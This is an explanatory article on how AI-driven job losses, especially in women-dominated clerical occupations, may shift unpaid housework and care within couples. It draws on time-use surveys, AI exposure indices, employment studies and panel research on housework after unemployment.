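# How AI-driven job and hour losses may change unpaid care work within households

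## What is unpaid care work, and what decides who does it?

Unpaid care work is the housework and direct care that people do without pay for their own household or family. Housework includes cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping and repairs. Direct care is looking after children or relatives who are ill, disabled or old. Economists usually distinguish unpaid care work from leisure on the grounds that a household could, in principle, pay someone else to do nearly all of it.

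Generative AI has renewed interest in unpaid care work because it can do much of the work of clerks, secretaries and customer service staff, most of whom are women. When one of these jobs disappears, the household typically loses a wage and gains 30 or 40 free hours a week. No study has yet followed households through job losses caused by AI, so researchers have to reason from older kinds of job loss.

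The line between housework and direct care depends partly on convention. American statisticians count making breakfast for a son as housework, playing with him as childcare, and watching television with him as leisure. Official definitions of unpaid work also differ in breadth. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, includes volunteering and travel.

Gross domestic product (GDP) excludes this work, and estimates of its value vary widely with the method used. The OECD's *Persistent gender gaps in paid and unpaid work* cites estimates for the G7 countries. At the wage of someone hired to do the tasks, unpaid household services are worth between 15% of GDP (Canada) and 26% (Italy). At the average wage across the economy, used to approximate what people give up by not doing paid work, they are worth between 44% (Japan) and 69% (Germany).

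### How many hours women and men do

The newest American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers people aged 15 and over in 2025. Women averaged 2.38 hours a day (16.7 a week) on household activities, and men 1.58 (11.1 a week). With shopping, care of household members and help for people in other households included, women averaged about 24.5 hours a week and men about 16.4. The unpaid work gap is women's weekly hours of unpaid care work minus men's, either on average or within one couple. Here the average gap is about 8 hours.

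Men did about 7 more hours of paid work a week than women, including commuting and job search, so their total work was nearly equal. Burda, Hamermesh and Weil have argued that men's and women's total work is also nearly equal in several rich countries, and Berik and Kongar (2012) tested this claim for American parents in *Time Use of Mothers and Fathers in Hard Times*. Across the OECD, women work 24 minutes a day longer than men, counting both paid and unpaid work. Even where the totals match, women do more of the unpaid work.

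Women and men also do different tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, women averaged 1.8 hours of laundry a week and men half an hour, while men spent twice as long as women on lawns and gardens. Laundry and dinner have to be done regularly even when people are busy, but lawn work can usually wait until the weekend. Both sexes averaged well under an hour a week caring for adults in their household, because only about 6% of people do any adult care on a given day.

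Surveys in other countries also show women doing more, by very different margins. The figures for Australia come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *How Australians use their time* (2026), and those for Austria from Statistics Austria's *Time use*. Yanatma's *Unpaid work in Europe* (2025) compiles OECD figures for 23 European countries. For South Korea, 김's *젊은 아빠 가사·돌봄 10년 새 2배 가까이…맞벌이 엄마 돌봄 '하루 2시간' 그대로* (2026) reports the government's analysis of how parents aged 25 to 39 spend their days. The table converts the daily averages to hours a week.

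| Country and group | Women | Men | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 8.1 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Australia, 2024 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 7.1 | Australian Bureau of Statistics |
| Austria, 2021/22 | 27.8 | 17.0 | 10.7 | Statistics Austria |
| South Korea, 2024, two-earner parents aged 25–39 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 김 |
| 23 European countries, average | 30.6 | 16.5 | 14.1 | Yanatma |
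| Sweden | 25.7 | 20.0 | 5.7 | Yanatma |
| Turkey | 35.6 | 7.9 | 27.7 | Yanatma |

The rows are not strictly comparable because age ranges, activity lists and survey methods vary. Some of the European data are also old, with Swedish figures from 2010 and Turkish figures from 2014–15. In April 2026, after Yanatma wrote, the OECD added newer surveys for Germany, Finland, Norway and several other countries to its *Time Use Database*.

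Worldwide the imbalance is larger. UN Women's *The Gender Snapshot 2025* (2025) reports that women and girls do 2.5 times as much unpaid domestic and care work as men. Care responsibilities kept 748 million people out of paid work altogether in 2023, 708 million of them women, according to *The impact of care responsibilities on women's labour force participation* (2024) by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

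### Diaries, recall questions and who answers

There are two main ways to find out how long people spend on housework. One is a time diary, a record of everything a person did on one day. The American survey works like this: an interviewer telephones one randomly chosen member of a household and goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., asking what the person did and for how long. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. Nobody may answer for anyone else. If two activities overlapped, only the main one counts, except that interviewers also ask when a child under 13 was in the person's care. (A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so the year's averages lean on the remaining months.)

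Other surveys ask people to estimate their hours instead of keeping a diary. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which the University of Michigan began in 1968, repeatedly interviews the same American families. It asks people roughly how many hours a week they spend cooking, cleaning and doing other work around the house, and how many their husband or wife spends. Gough and Killewald use the PSID in *Unemployment in Families*, though they note that such questions consistently produce higher totals than diaries do.

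Reported housework also depends on which spouse answers the survey. Earlier work on the PSID found that married men report doing about 3 hours more core housework a week than their wives say they do, while husbands and wives roughly agree about the wives' hours. In Gough and Killewald's own data, husbands gave higher figures than wives for both partners' housework, by 2.1 hours for the husband's and about an hour for the wife's.

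Childcare is even harder to measure, because so much of it happens alongside something else. American women living with a child under 6 spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity in 2025, about 20 hours a week. They had a young child in their care for another 6.1 hours a day while doing other things. The average woman in this group could truthfully report 20 hours a week or 62, depending on whether she counts those additional hours. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE, 2026), an EU agency, surveyed 65,202 people across the EU online in late 2024 and reports that women were more than twice as likely as men to give over 35 hours of childcare a week. The ratio is informative, but the 35 hours depend on what people took the question to mean.

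Diaries are therefore the better guide to how much unpaid work people do, but the American ones are poorly suited to studying job loss because they cover only one person per household on one day. Berik and Kongar note that the mothers and fathers in their diary sample are not married to each other, so they cannot observe how a couple divides its work. They also cannot compare the same person before and after losing a job. The PSID follows both partners over the years but measures their time crudely. Austria's survey has everyone over 10 in a household keep a diary for two days, which shows how couples divide their work, but it does not return to them after a layoff.

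### The economics of an hour at home

Economists treat a household as a small producer. A person divides the available hours T among paid work M, unpaid work H and leisure L:

T = M + H + L

Meals, clean rooms and supervised children come from two inputs, the household's own unpaid hours H and the substitutes X that it buys, such as takeaway food, a cleaner or an after-school club. The money for the substitutes has to come from somewhere:

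wM + V = pX + C

Here w is the hourly wage after tax, V is other income (a partner's pay, unemployment benefit), p is the price of substitutes, and C is everything else the household buys. Someone with a job and some choice over their hours gives up w for each hour spent at home, so buying a substitute makes sense when it costs less than w per hour saved.

Anna and Mark are an invented couple with a seven-year-old. Anna is a payroll clerk who takes home $20 an hour for 35 hours a week. Mark, a technician, takes home $28 an hour for 40 hours. They buy ten hours a week of after-school care at $12 an hour. They also buy prepared meals, which save about four hours of cooking a week and cost an extra $15 for each hour saved. A cleaner would cost $22 an hour, so they clean the house themselves.

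Now Anna's employer hands the payroll to software and lets her go. This is displacement: the employer no longer needs the work, however well she did it. Her weekly paid hours, M, fall from 35 to zero. An hour of unpaid work at home no longer means giving up $20 in pay. She gives up only an hour of rest or job hunting, and if that is worth less than $12 to her, the club and the prepared meals are no longer worth buying. The couple's weekly income also drops from $1,820 to $1,120 before any benefits, which makes every substitute harder to afford. If she collects the child and cooks from scratch, she does 14 more hours of unpaid work and saves $180, about a quarter of her lost pay.

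Berik and Kongar recount that macroeconomists had long predicted something like this for whole economies in recession, with households making at home what they used to buy. In the model, H and L together must rise by the 35 hours that M fell, but the split between them isn't fixed. Unemployment benefit softens the fall in income, and a household can also accept simpler meals and less cleaning instead of replacing all the services it used to buy with its own work.

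The equations also contain nothing that identifies a person as a wife or a husband. If Mark had lost his job, he too could have taken over the 14 hours and saved the $180.

### Three theories of who does the work

Suppose that before the layoff Anna does 18 hours of unpaid care work a week and Mark does 10. Social scientists have three main explanations for such a split, and each implies something about how a job loss will affect it.

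Time availability is the theory that whoever has fewer hours of paid work does more of the unpaid work. Anna does 35 hours of paid work a week and Mark does 40, which accounts for some of her extra 8 hours of unpaid work. Under this theory, if Anna lost her job, she would take on much more of the unpaid work and Mark would do less. If Mark lost his, the reverse would happen on a slightly larger scale, because he would lose more paid hours.

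According to the theory of relative resources, the partner who earns more can bargain to do less unpaid work, assuming that people generally dislike doing it. Anna brings in 38% of the couple's earnings. If she loses her job, her share falls to zero, her bargaining position weakens, and she does more unpaid work than her free time alone would explain. Mark's share would fall further, from 62% to zero, so this theory also implies a larger shift when he is the one out of work.

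In an older economic argument, a similar division arises without any bargaining, because a couple gains if the partner with the lower wage specialises in unpaid work at home. The OECD considers this argument less persuasive now that many women earn as much as their partners or more.

Gender norms are shared expectations that women do the caring and men the earning, and they can outweigh both time and money. When Anna loses her job, these norms encourage her to do more unpaid work. When Mark loses paid work, his free hours and lost pay give him reasons to do more at home, but the norms discourage it, so his unpaid work should rise by less than hers would. Sociologists describe housework as one of the ways people "do gender", in which case doing the ironing affects how a man sees himself.

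| Theory | Anna loses her job | Mark loses his job |
|---|---|---|
| Time availability | Anna does much more, Mark less | Mark does much more, Anna less |
| Relative resources | Anna does more still | Mark does more still, by a wider margin |
| Gender norms | Anna does more still | Mark does only a little more |
| Gender norms, strong version | Anna does more still | Mark does less than before |

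All of the theories predict the same direction of change when a wife loses her job, so her case is a poor test of them. Their predictions differ when a husband loses his job.

The strong version in the last row is called gender display or gender deviance neutralisation. The claim is that when a husband earns less than his wife, he does less housework and she does more, to make up for departing from convention over money. Brines (1994) found some support for this. Husbands who had recently become unemployed did more housework than employed husbands, but the long-term unemployed did no more and perhaps less. Gough and Killewald describe the evidence since then as mixed. Critics, including Gough and Killewald, argue that a wife's housework depends on her own earnings and not on how they compare with her husband's, because her earnings pay for takeaways and a cleaner. Gough and Killewald's own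 panel results also count against the claim, since husbands did more housework on average when unemployed.

The milder version has better support. Statistics Austria's *Women work longer hours than men* (2023) reports that a woman does more than half of the housework even when she does the larger share of the couple's paid hours. Neither free time nor, in most such couples, money would explain this. The Korean figures show a similar pattern for fathers. Among young parents with two earners, mothers spent 4 hours a day on housework and care and fathers 2 hours 17 minutes. With one earner, mothers spent 7 hours 28 minutes and fathers 2 hours 11. The difference between the two kinds of couple is nearly three and a half hours for mothers, much as time availability implies, but only six minutes for fathers. Attitudes fit this pattern. In a recent EU survey that the OECD cites, over 40% of people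 disagreed that, when a family wants a parent at home with the children and the father earns less than the mother, he should be the one to give up work.

A weak response from Mark would not be conclusive by itself. Gough and Killewald expect any couple to be somewhat slow to change who does what, because routines take effort to renegotiate and the person who has always done the cooking is better at it. Mark may also expect to be back at work within a month.

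### Comparing a couple with itself

One way to measure the effect of losing a job is to compare people with and without jobs. Among American parents living with a child under 18 in 2025, mothers without a job spent about 17 more hours a week on household activities and care of household members than employed mothers, and had 7 more hours of leisure. Fathers without a job did 6 more hours of this unpaid work than employed fathers and had 22 more hours of leisure.

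Those numbers can't show how much gender norms matter, because "not employed" covers the recently laid off together with students, people too ill to work, and parents who left their jobs to be at home. Even among employed people, hours of paid work are partly a choice. A woman may look for a part-time job because she expects to do most of the housework, so it would be a mistake to explain her housework by her short hours. Gough and Killewald study unemployment instead because the employer usually decides it and it comes suddenly.

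They also use a fixed-effects model, a statistical method that compares the same person or couple at different times, so that their lasting traits cannot drive the result. In simplified notation:

housework(i,t) = β × unemployed(i,t) + controls(i,t) + α(i) + ε(i,t)

The subscript i identifies the person and t the year. The term α(i) covers everything about that person that stays the same over time, such as tidiness, upbringing or a fixed belief about who should do the dishes. The number of interest, β, is the change in weekly housework associated with being unemployed, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

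Suppose Anna reports 12 hours of housework in each year she has a job and 18 in the year she does not, while her neighbour Beth reports 25 and 31. A researcher who saw only a year when Beth was out of work and Anna was employed would compare 31 hours with 12 and attribute the whole 19-hour difference to unemployment. The fixed-effects model compares each woman with her own average and gives an effect of 6 hours for both. The other 13 hours are the extra housework Beth does whether or not she has a job. People who never lose a job add nothing directly to the estimate of β, though they help to estimate the effects of the control variables.

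The method also largely corrects for the PSID's crude question. If a husband exaggerates his housework by 3 hours every year, the exaggeration is part of his α and drops out. Gough and Killewald also treat each marriage as a separate case, so that a man's habits with his first wife do not serve as the baseline for his second marriage. Their controls include children, home ownership, local unemployment and which partner answered the questions. They leave out family income because having less money for takeaway food is one of the ways unemployment raises housework, and controlling for income would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

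Comparing people with their earlier selves cannot separate the effect of losing a job from the effects of other things that change at the same time. A woman whose health collapses may lose her job and stop cleaning in the same month, and the drop in her housework will look like an effect of unemployment. People may also change how they report housework. Someone who feels awkward about being out of work may exaggerate their housework to seem busy, and because the exaggeration begins with the layoff, the comparison does not remove it.

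## Which jobs is AI removing, and who holds them?

Whether AI adds more to women's unpaid work or to men's depends partly on whose jobs it removes. In theory, clerical workers such as secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and payroll clerks look most at risk, and most of them are women. But by late 2026 economists had found little sign that AI was putting large numbers of people out of work. They had better evidence that American employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work that AI does well.

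### Exposure and displacement

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. A high score does not mean that employers will cut the job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) describes exposure as often necessary for displacement by AI, but not sufficient.

In a standard economic model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and new technology changes the demand for workers in three ways. It takes over some tasks, so the same output needs less labour. It lowers costs, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. It also creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

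Suppose a payroll bureau employs four clerks for 35 hours a week each, or 140 hours, and software takes over 60% of the work. With the same clients, the bureau needs only 56 hours, less than two clerks' time. If lower prices double its business, it needs 112. If business doubles and someone must also spend 28 hours a week checking the software's output and correcting its mistakes, the bureau is back to 140 hours and four clerks. The clerks' exposure score is the same in all three cases. When the bureau needs fewer hours, it could also shorten everyone's week, or keep all four clerks and leave a post empty when one retires.

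### How researchers score an occupation

Most American indices start from O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Manning and Aguirre use scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Their method classifies each task by whether a language model of GPT-4's class could double a worker's productivity at it. Tasks that the model could speed up by itself count fully, and tasks that would also need extra software count half. If a payroll clerk had ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind, five of the second and one that AI could not speed up, the job's exposure would be:

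(4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65

People or language models can rate exposure to AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses language models, so its scores depend on the models' assessments of what language models can do.

The ILO built its index with Poland's National Research Institute. The researchers used nearly 30,000 job descriptions, surveys of workers, expert reviews and AI models, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). They sorted the exposed occupations into four categories, based on the average exposure of each occupation's tasks and how much exposure varies between them. In the top category, nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, leaving little for a person to do. Data entry clerks, typists, bookkeeping clerks and administrative secretaries are among the most exposed.

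In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's fall in the top exposure category, according to United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap*. Worldwide, the shares are 4.7% and 2.4%. A further ILO brief from March 2026 found that about 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed, against 16% of male-dominated ones, according to Diversity UK's summary, *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* (2026). These percentages count occupations regardless of how many people work in them, so they do not update the 9.6%. On a separate measure in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), women are more exposed than men in most of 138 countries. The largest exceptions are countries where many women work in agriculture.

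The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve*, by contrast, finds that women and men are about equally exposed to AI on average across 22 countries. Its index compares the abilities an occupation requires with what AI can technically do. Chief executives, IT professionals, scientists and engineers score highest, and women hold under 35% of those jobs. Clerks, who are mostly women, also score high, and women without degrees are heavily over-represented among them. The ILO's top category captures mainly the clerks, because it covers jobs that AI could do almost entirely.

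Exposure scores also go out of date, so any index based on GPT-4 understates what current models can do. One of the researchers on the ILO project wrote for eTrade for all, a trade and development initiative, that exposure had grown since 2023 in professional and technical jobs such as financial analyst. The team also studied Polish workplaces and observed that many clerical tasks are harder to automate in practice than in theory.

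Exposure to AI also differs from use of it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries, reports that women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to use generative AI, even within the same broad occupation. More recent research cited in the paper suggests that the gap had become much smaller by late 2025. The gap may matter little for displacement, since an employer can automate payroll whether or not the payroll clerk uses generative AI.

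### Clerical workers and their capacity to adapt

Two people with the same exposure score may fare very differently after a layoff, so Manning and Aguirre built an index of "adaptive capacity", or how well workers could get through a job loss and into new work. The index covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the American workforce. They summarised the results with two colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026).

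The index has four components, each measured for a whole occupation: typical savings, how well skills transfer to other occupations (with more weight on those likely to grow), the density of jobs where the workers live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. The researchers chose these because earlier studies link each one to how people fare after a layoff. Among Americans who lost jobs in the Great Recession, for example, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44. Savings protect a household's spending and let people search for longer. Manning and Aguirre cite Danish research in which households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. A household with few savings is likely to give up takeaway meals and a cleaner sooner.

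The researchers put the four components on a common scale and combined them. They call an occupation "vulnerable" if it ranks in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

Most workers exposed to AI are fairly well placed to adapt. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in vulnerable occupations. About 86% of this group, roughly 5.2 million, are women, and the other 0.9 million are men.

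| Large vulnerable occupations | Workers |
|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 831,000 |

The list also includes court clerks, door-to-door sales workers and payroll clerks, like Anna in the invented example. The vulnerable occupations make up 2.4% to 6.9% of jobs in American metropolitan areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many office staff.

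In the version of their study published as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations and count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. Their method classifies whole occupations by cut-off points, so the total can change a great deal when one large occupation crosses a threshold. Moving the 2.5 million office clerks just across one would account for most of the difference between the two versions. The finding that vulnerable workers are mainly clerical and administrative staff is more reliable than the headcount, since it holds in both versions.

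The researchers also acknowledge that an occupation's average hides wide differences between, say, a 30-year-old secretary in Chicago and a 58-year-old one in a small town. They note too that most of the evidence behind the index comes from isolated layoffs, after which workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and bookkeepers at the same time, a secretary could not easily become a receptionist, and the index would understate her difficulty. None of the index's four components measures whether she has a partner's wage to live on or children to look after, which limits its use for studying unpaid work.

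### Has employment fallen in exposed occupations?

The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) is the most detailed American comparison of men and women. It compares employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. Pew scored 480 occupations for AI exposure, from 0 for the least exposed to 3.5. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a local news summary, gives example scores of 0.80 for carpenters, 1.14 for home health aides, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.09 for accountants.

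Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, sets out the results by education:

| Education | Men, change per point of exposure | Women, change per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |
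| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

These figures compare employment growth between more and less exposed occupations, and are not growth rates for any one occupation. The −9.5% in the first row means that among women with no more than a high school diploma, employment did about 9.5% worse with each step up the exposure scale. Men's employment fell by 4.9% at the bottom of the scale and rose by 17.8% at the top, while women's hardly changed at either end (−0.1% and +0.5%). Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 9.3% overall, so Pew did not find that exposed jobs were disappearing.

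Pew cautions that the analysis cannot show whether AI caused any of this. One problem is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at the end of the years Pew left out of its averages (2020–22). Omitting those years does not remove changes that took place then and lasted, such as early retirements or the growth of remote work.

Education also complicates the comparison. The overall estimate for women is slightly positive, although it is strongly negative for women without degrees and close to zero for graduates. A likely reason is that the mix of workers changed. If graduates became a larger share of working women and mostly took exposed jobs, women's employment in those jobs could hold steady while the number of women there without degrees fell. Some of the −9.5% may then reflect graduates replacing retiring secretaries, which would have happened without AI. This is unlikely to be the whole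 explanation, because men's education was changing too, and men without degrees gained in exposed occupations.

The different jobs that men and women hold only partly explain the sex difference. Adkins points out that women without degrees often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, while men without degrees more often drive trucks, build houses or move freight. This explains why the decline Pew found applies to many women, and why the gains in exposed jobs apply to relatively few men. But Pew compared the growth of men's and women's employment within the same occupation, so if AI were responsible for the gap, it would have to affect a female customer service representative more than a male one. That could happen if women have more routine duties or less secure contracts. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that employers exposed to AI cut part-time,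 fixed-term and low-paid jobs first, and that women hold a disproportionate share of them.

The OECD found the opposite pattern between 2012 and 2022, when employment in the 22 countries it studied grew faster in exposed occupations, and women's employment grew faster than men's. The analysis controlled for other technologies, trade and how easily firms could move the work abroad. But the OECD doubts that AI created these opportunities. It suggests that women were entering graduate occupations that men had dominated. Women's share of chief executives, for example, rose from 25% to 32%.

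The OECD and Pew findings can both be true. The OECD's data end just as generative AI arrived, and its index gives the highest scores to graduate professions, where women were gaining ground. Pew's gap between men and women comes mainly from workers without degrees. A household where the wife is an engineer and one where she is a receptionist may both count as "exposed" but face quite different prospects.

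### Layoffs, and jobs that employers do not fill

Most studies of total employment in 2026 found little or no displacement by AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses government data on American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. It found that, since late 2022, industries with workforces more exposed to AI had not lost more jobs at existing workplaces or gained more jobs at new ones than comparable industries. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

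Direct counts of AI-attributed layoffs are small but hard to interpret. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 corporate job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. The bank also sees the effects spreading from technology firms to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, the last of which employs many clerical workers.

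Workers' own reports suggest far more losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% reported losing a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to AI. Three percent of the roughly 145 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's data would be more than 4 million people, about twenty times the Goldman Sachs total. Neither total is a good estimate of displacement, because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it, and people who lose a job often do not know exactly why. The survey's 3% is also fewer than 40 people.

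The evidence of a fall in hiring is stronger. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

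The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming to know how much of it AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such effect on unemployment. In the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. The two findings are compatible if young people who cannot find work in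 exposed occupations take jobs in other occupations, which would fit the 10% growth there.

Slower hiring may extend beyond the young. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than growth before the pandemic would imply. The researchers describe the missing workers as people firms never hired, but add that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Seo and Chung cite a Work Foundation survey of over a thousand employers in Britain in August 2026, in which 36% had cut entry-level jobs. Most of the larger firms gave AI and automation as the cause.

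AI therefore seems to have affected somewhat different people so far from those Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable. In their index, an older workforce makes an occupation more vulnerable, and many of the secretaries and office clerks on their list are well past 25. Experienced clerical workers may be safe for now because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, or because experience is harder to automate than the written procedures a new recruit learns. Even without mass layoffs, AI would be adding to a decades-old decline in clerical work, according to a CBS News report on the Brookings study.

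Women who lose clerical jobs are looking for work in an economy that is adding many jobs for women. Konczal (2026), in *Why Are Women Over 100% of Jobs Gained Under Trump's Second Term?*, calculates that the United States added 759,000 jobs between December 2024 and August 2026, while the number of employed men fell by 6,000. Private education and health services, where 77% of workers are women, added 1,029,000 jobs, more than the net gain for the whole economy. A laid-off receptionist may find work as a medical assistant or a care aide if she can complete the training, accept the pay and work the shifts.

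The effect of AI on unpaid work depends on whether it removes jobs through layoffs or slower hiring. A layoff suddenly frees up a worker's week, so studies that follow couples over time can measure how their unpaid work changes afterwards. Slower hiring changes people's weeks less abruptly. A young woman may live with her parents for longer or take a different kind of job. A mother who left paid work when her children were small may find fewer office jobs to return to, and continue doing most of the housework for years longer than she intended. Studies of layoffs would not include her, because she had no job to lose.

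## What happens to housework when a husband or a wife loses a job?

People who lose a job do more housework afterwards, and their partners usually do a little less. Studies that follow the same couples over time have found this in the United States, Germany, Britain and Australia, but their results differ on whether a husband's or a wife's job loss has the larger effect. In the American data, an unemployed wife adds twice as many hours of housework as an unemployed husband. In the German data, a husband's unemployment has the larger effect. The clerical jobs most exposed to AI are held mainly by women, so the effect of AI job losses on housework depends heavily on which pattern is more typical.

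### American couples, 1979–2007

Gough and Killewald followed 10,390 couples in the PSID between 1979 and 2007, with about seven interviews per couple. The couples were married or had lived together for at least a year, and they left the sample when either partner passed 60. People counted as unemployed if they had no job when interviewed and were looking for one. People who were keeping house or had retired were a separate group. The table shows the change in weekly housework hours compared with years when the same person had a job.

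| | Wife's housework | Husband's housework | Couple's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife unemployed | +6.4 | −1.6 | +4.8 |
| Husband unemployed | −1.3 | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Wife keeping house or retired | +9.7 | −1.6 | +8.1 |
| Husband keeping house or retired | −2.4 | +3.9 | +1.5 |

A wife's unemployment widens the gap between her housework and her husband's by about 8 hours a week, and a husband's unemployment narrows it by about 4.5 hours. For comparison, a first child adds 6.1 hours to a wife's weekly housework in the same data.

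Most of the extra housework is work that neither spouse did before the job loss. When a wife is unemployed, only 1.6 of her 6.4 extra hours replace housework her husband has stopped doing, and the other 4.8 add to the couple's total. Gough and Killewald attribute the increase to the two forces in the household model, the lower opportunity cost of time and the loss of income. They offer this only as a likely mechanism because they had no data on what couples bought.

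The direction of these changes fits both time availability and relative resources, but neither theory explains their size very well. Both imply a larger change when the husband loses his job. If a wife loses 35 paid hours, like Anna, and a husband loses 40, like Mark, the American averages work out to about 11 more minutes of housework per paid hour lost for her and about 5 for him. Gender norms are the obvious explanation for the difference, but the strong version of that theory fails here, because unemployed husbands took on a larger share of the couple's housework.

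The larger figures for wives who were keeping house do not show how an unemployed woman's housework would change if she gave up looking for work. Ending her search would free some hours, but some of the wives in this group probably left their jobs because they wanted to do more at home, and a fixed-effects model cannot control for a motive that changes from one year to the next.

How much housework an unemployed husband added also depended on how much his wife had worked for pay in the year before he lost his job. He added 3.9 hours if she had worked full time, 3.2 if she had worked part time and 2.2 if she was a homemaker. Homemakers had the most housework to hand over, but theirs fell by only half an hour, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wives with part-time jobs cut their housework by 2.0 hours and wives with full-time jobs by 1.0, though the difference between those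 two groups could be due to chance. Even the husbands of full-time workers added far fewer hours than unemployed wives did.

The main results held for parents and childless couples, for graduates and non-graduates, for Black and non-Black couples, and in each of three periods between 1979 and 2007. The exceptions were cohabiting, Latino and immigrant couples, whose total housework fell slightly when the man was unemployed because the woman cut back by more than he added. Gough and Killewald draw no firm conclusion from these exceptions, because each group had only 100 to 250 spells of unemployment for each sex.

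Besides being old, the study does not cover childcare, which its survey question does not mention. Respondents may also overlook tasks such as mending the car or clearing the gutters. In another American survey, such tasks and yard work made up about 40% of married men's household work and 6% of married women's. Some unemployed husbands may therefore have spent their extra time on work that the study missed.

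Surveys that interview people every year or two are also more likely to catch someone who is out of work for ten months than someone who is out for six weeks, so their averages give more weight to long spells. "Unemployed" is a broader category than "displaced", because it includes people who quit or whose temporary jobs ended.

### German couples, 1991–2015

Voßemer and Heyne (2019), in *Unemployment and Housework in Couples*, applied fixed-effects models to 12,183 couples from the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same German households every year. They also found that unemployment raises a couple's total housework. But a husband's unemployment changed both his own and his wife's housework hours more than a wife's unemployment did.

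They also tested whether the response grows or fades as unemployment continues, and found that housework changed immediately and then stayed at its new level. This counts against Brines's suggestion that husbands do less at home the longer they are unemployed. It also counts against the idea that couples change only slowly, which Gough and Killewald offered as a reason why American couples did not reorganise their housework more thoroughly.

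Voßemer and Heyne divided housework into tasks that women usually do, tasks that men usually do and neutral tasks. Unemployed wives responded most strongly in the tasks typical of women, and unemployed husbands in those typical of men. But husbands also took on substantially more routine chores. Voßemer and Heyne conclude that time availability or relative resources explains the division of housework after a job loss better than gender norms do, though they accept that the results by task also fit gender norms. Their conclusion seems right, because husbands lose more hours and pay than wives and, in Germany, changed their housework more, as both theories imply.

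German couples have tended to divide household tasks by gender. In *Separate Housework Spheres*, Jessen, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues (2024) analysed diaries from East Germany in its last years and from West Germany just after reunification. East Germany expected nearly every woman to work full time, while West German policy favoured a main male earner. In both places, men did almost the same amount of housework whether or not their wives had full-time jobs. Women cleaned, cooked and shopped, and men built and repaired. Diaries from 70,925 households in 17 countries show the same division of tasks. Jessen and colleagues attribute this division partly to skills and habits learned early, since teenage girls already spend more time than boys on routine chores.

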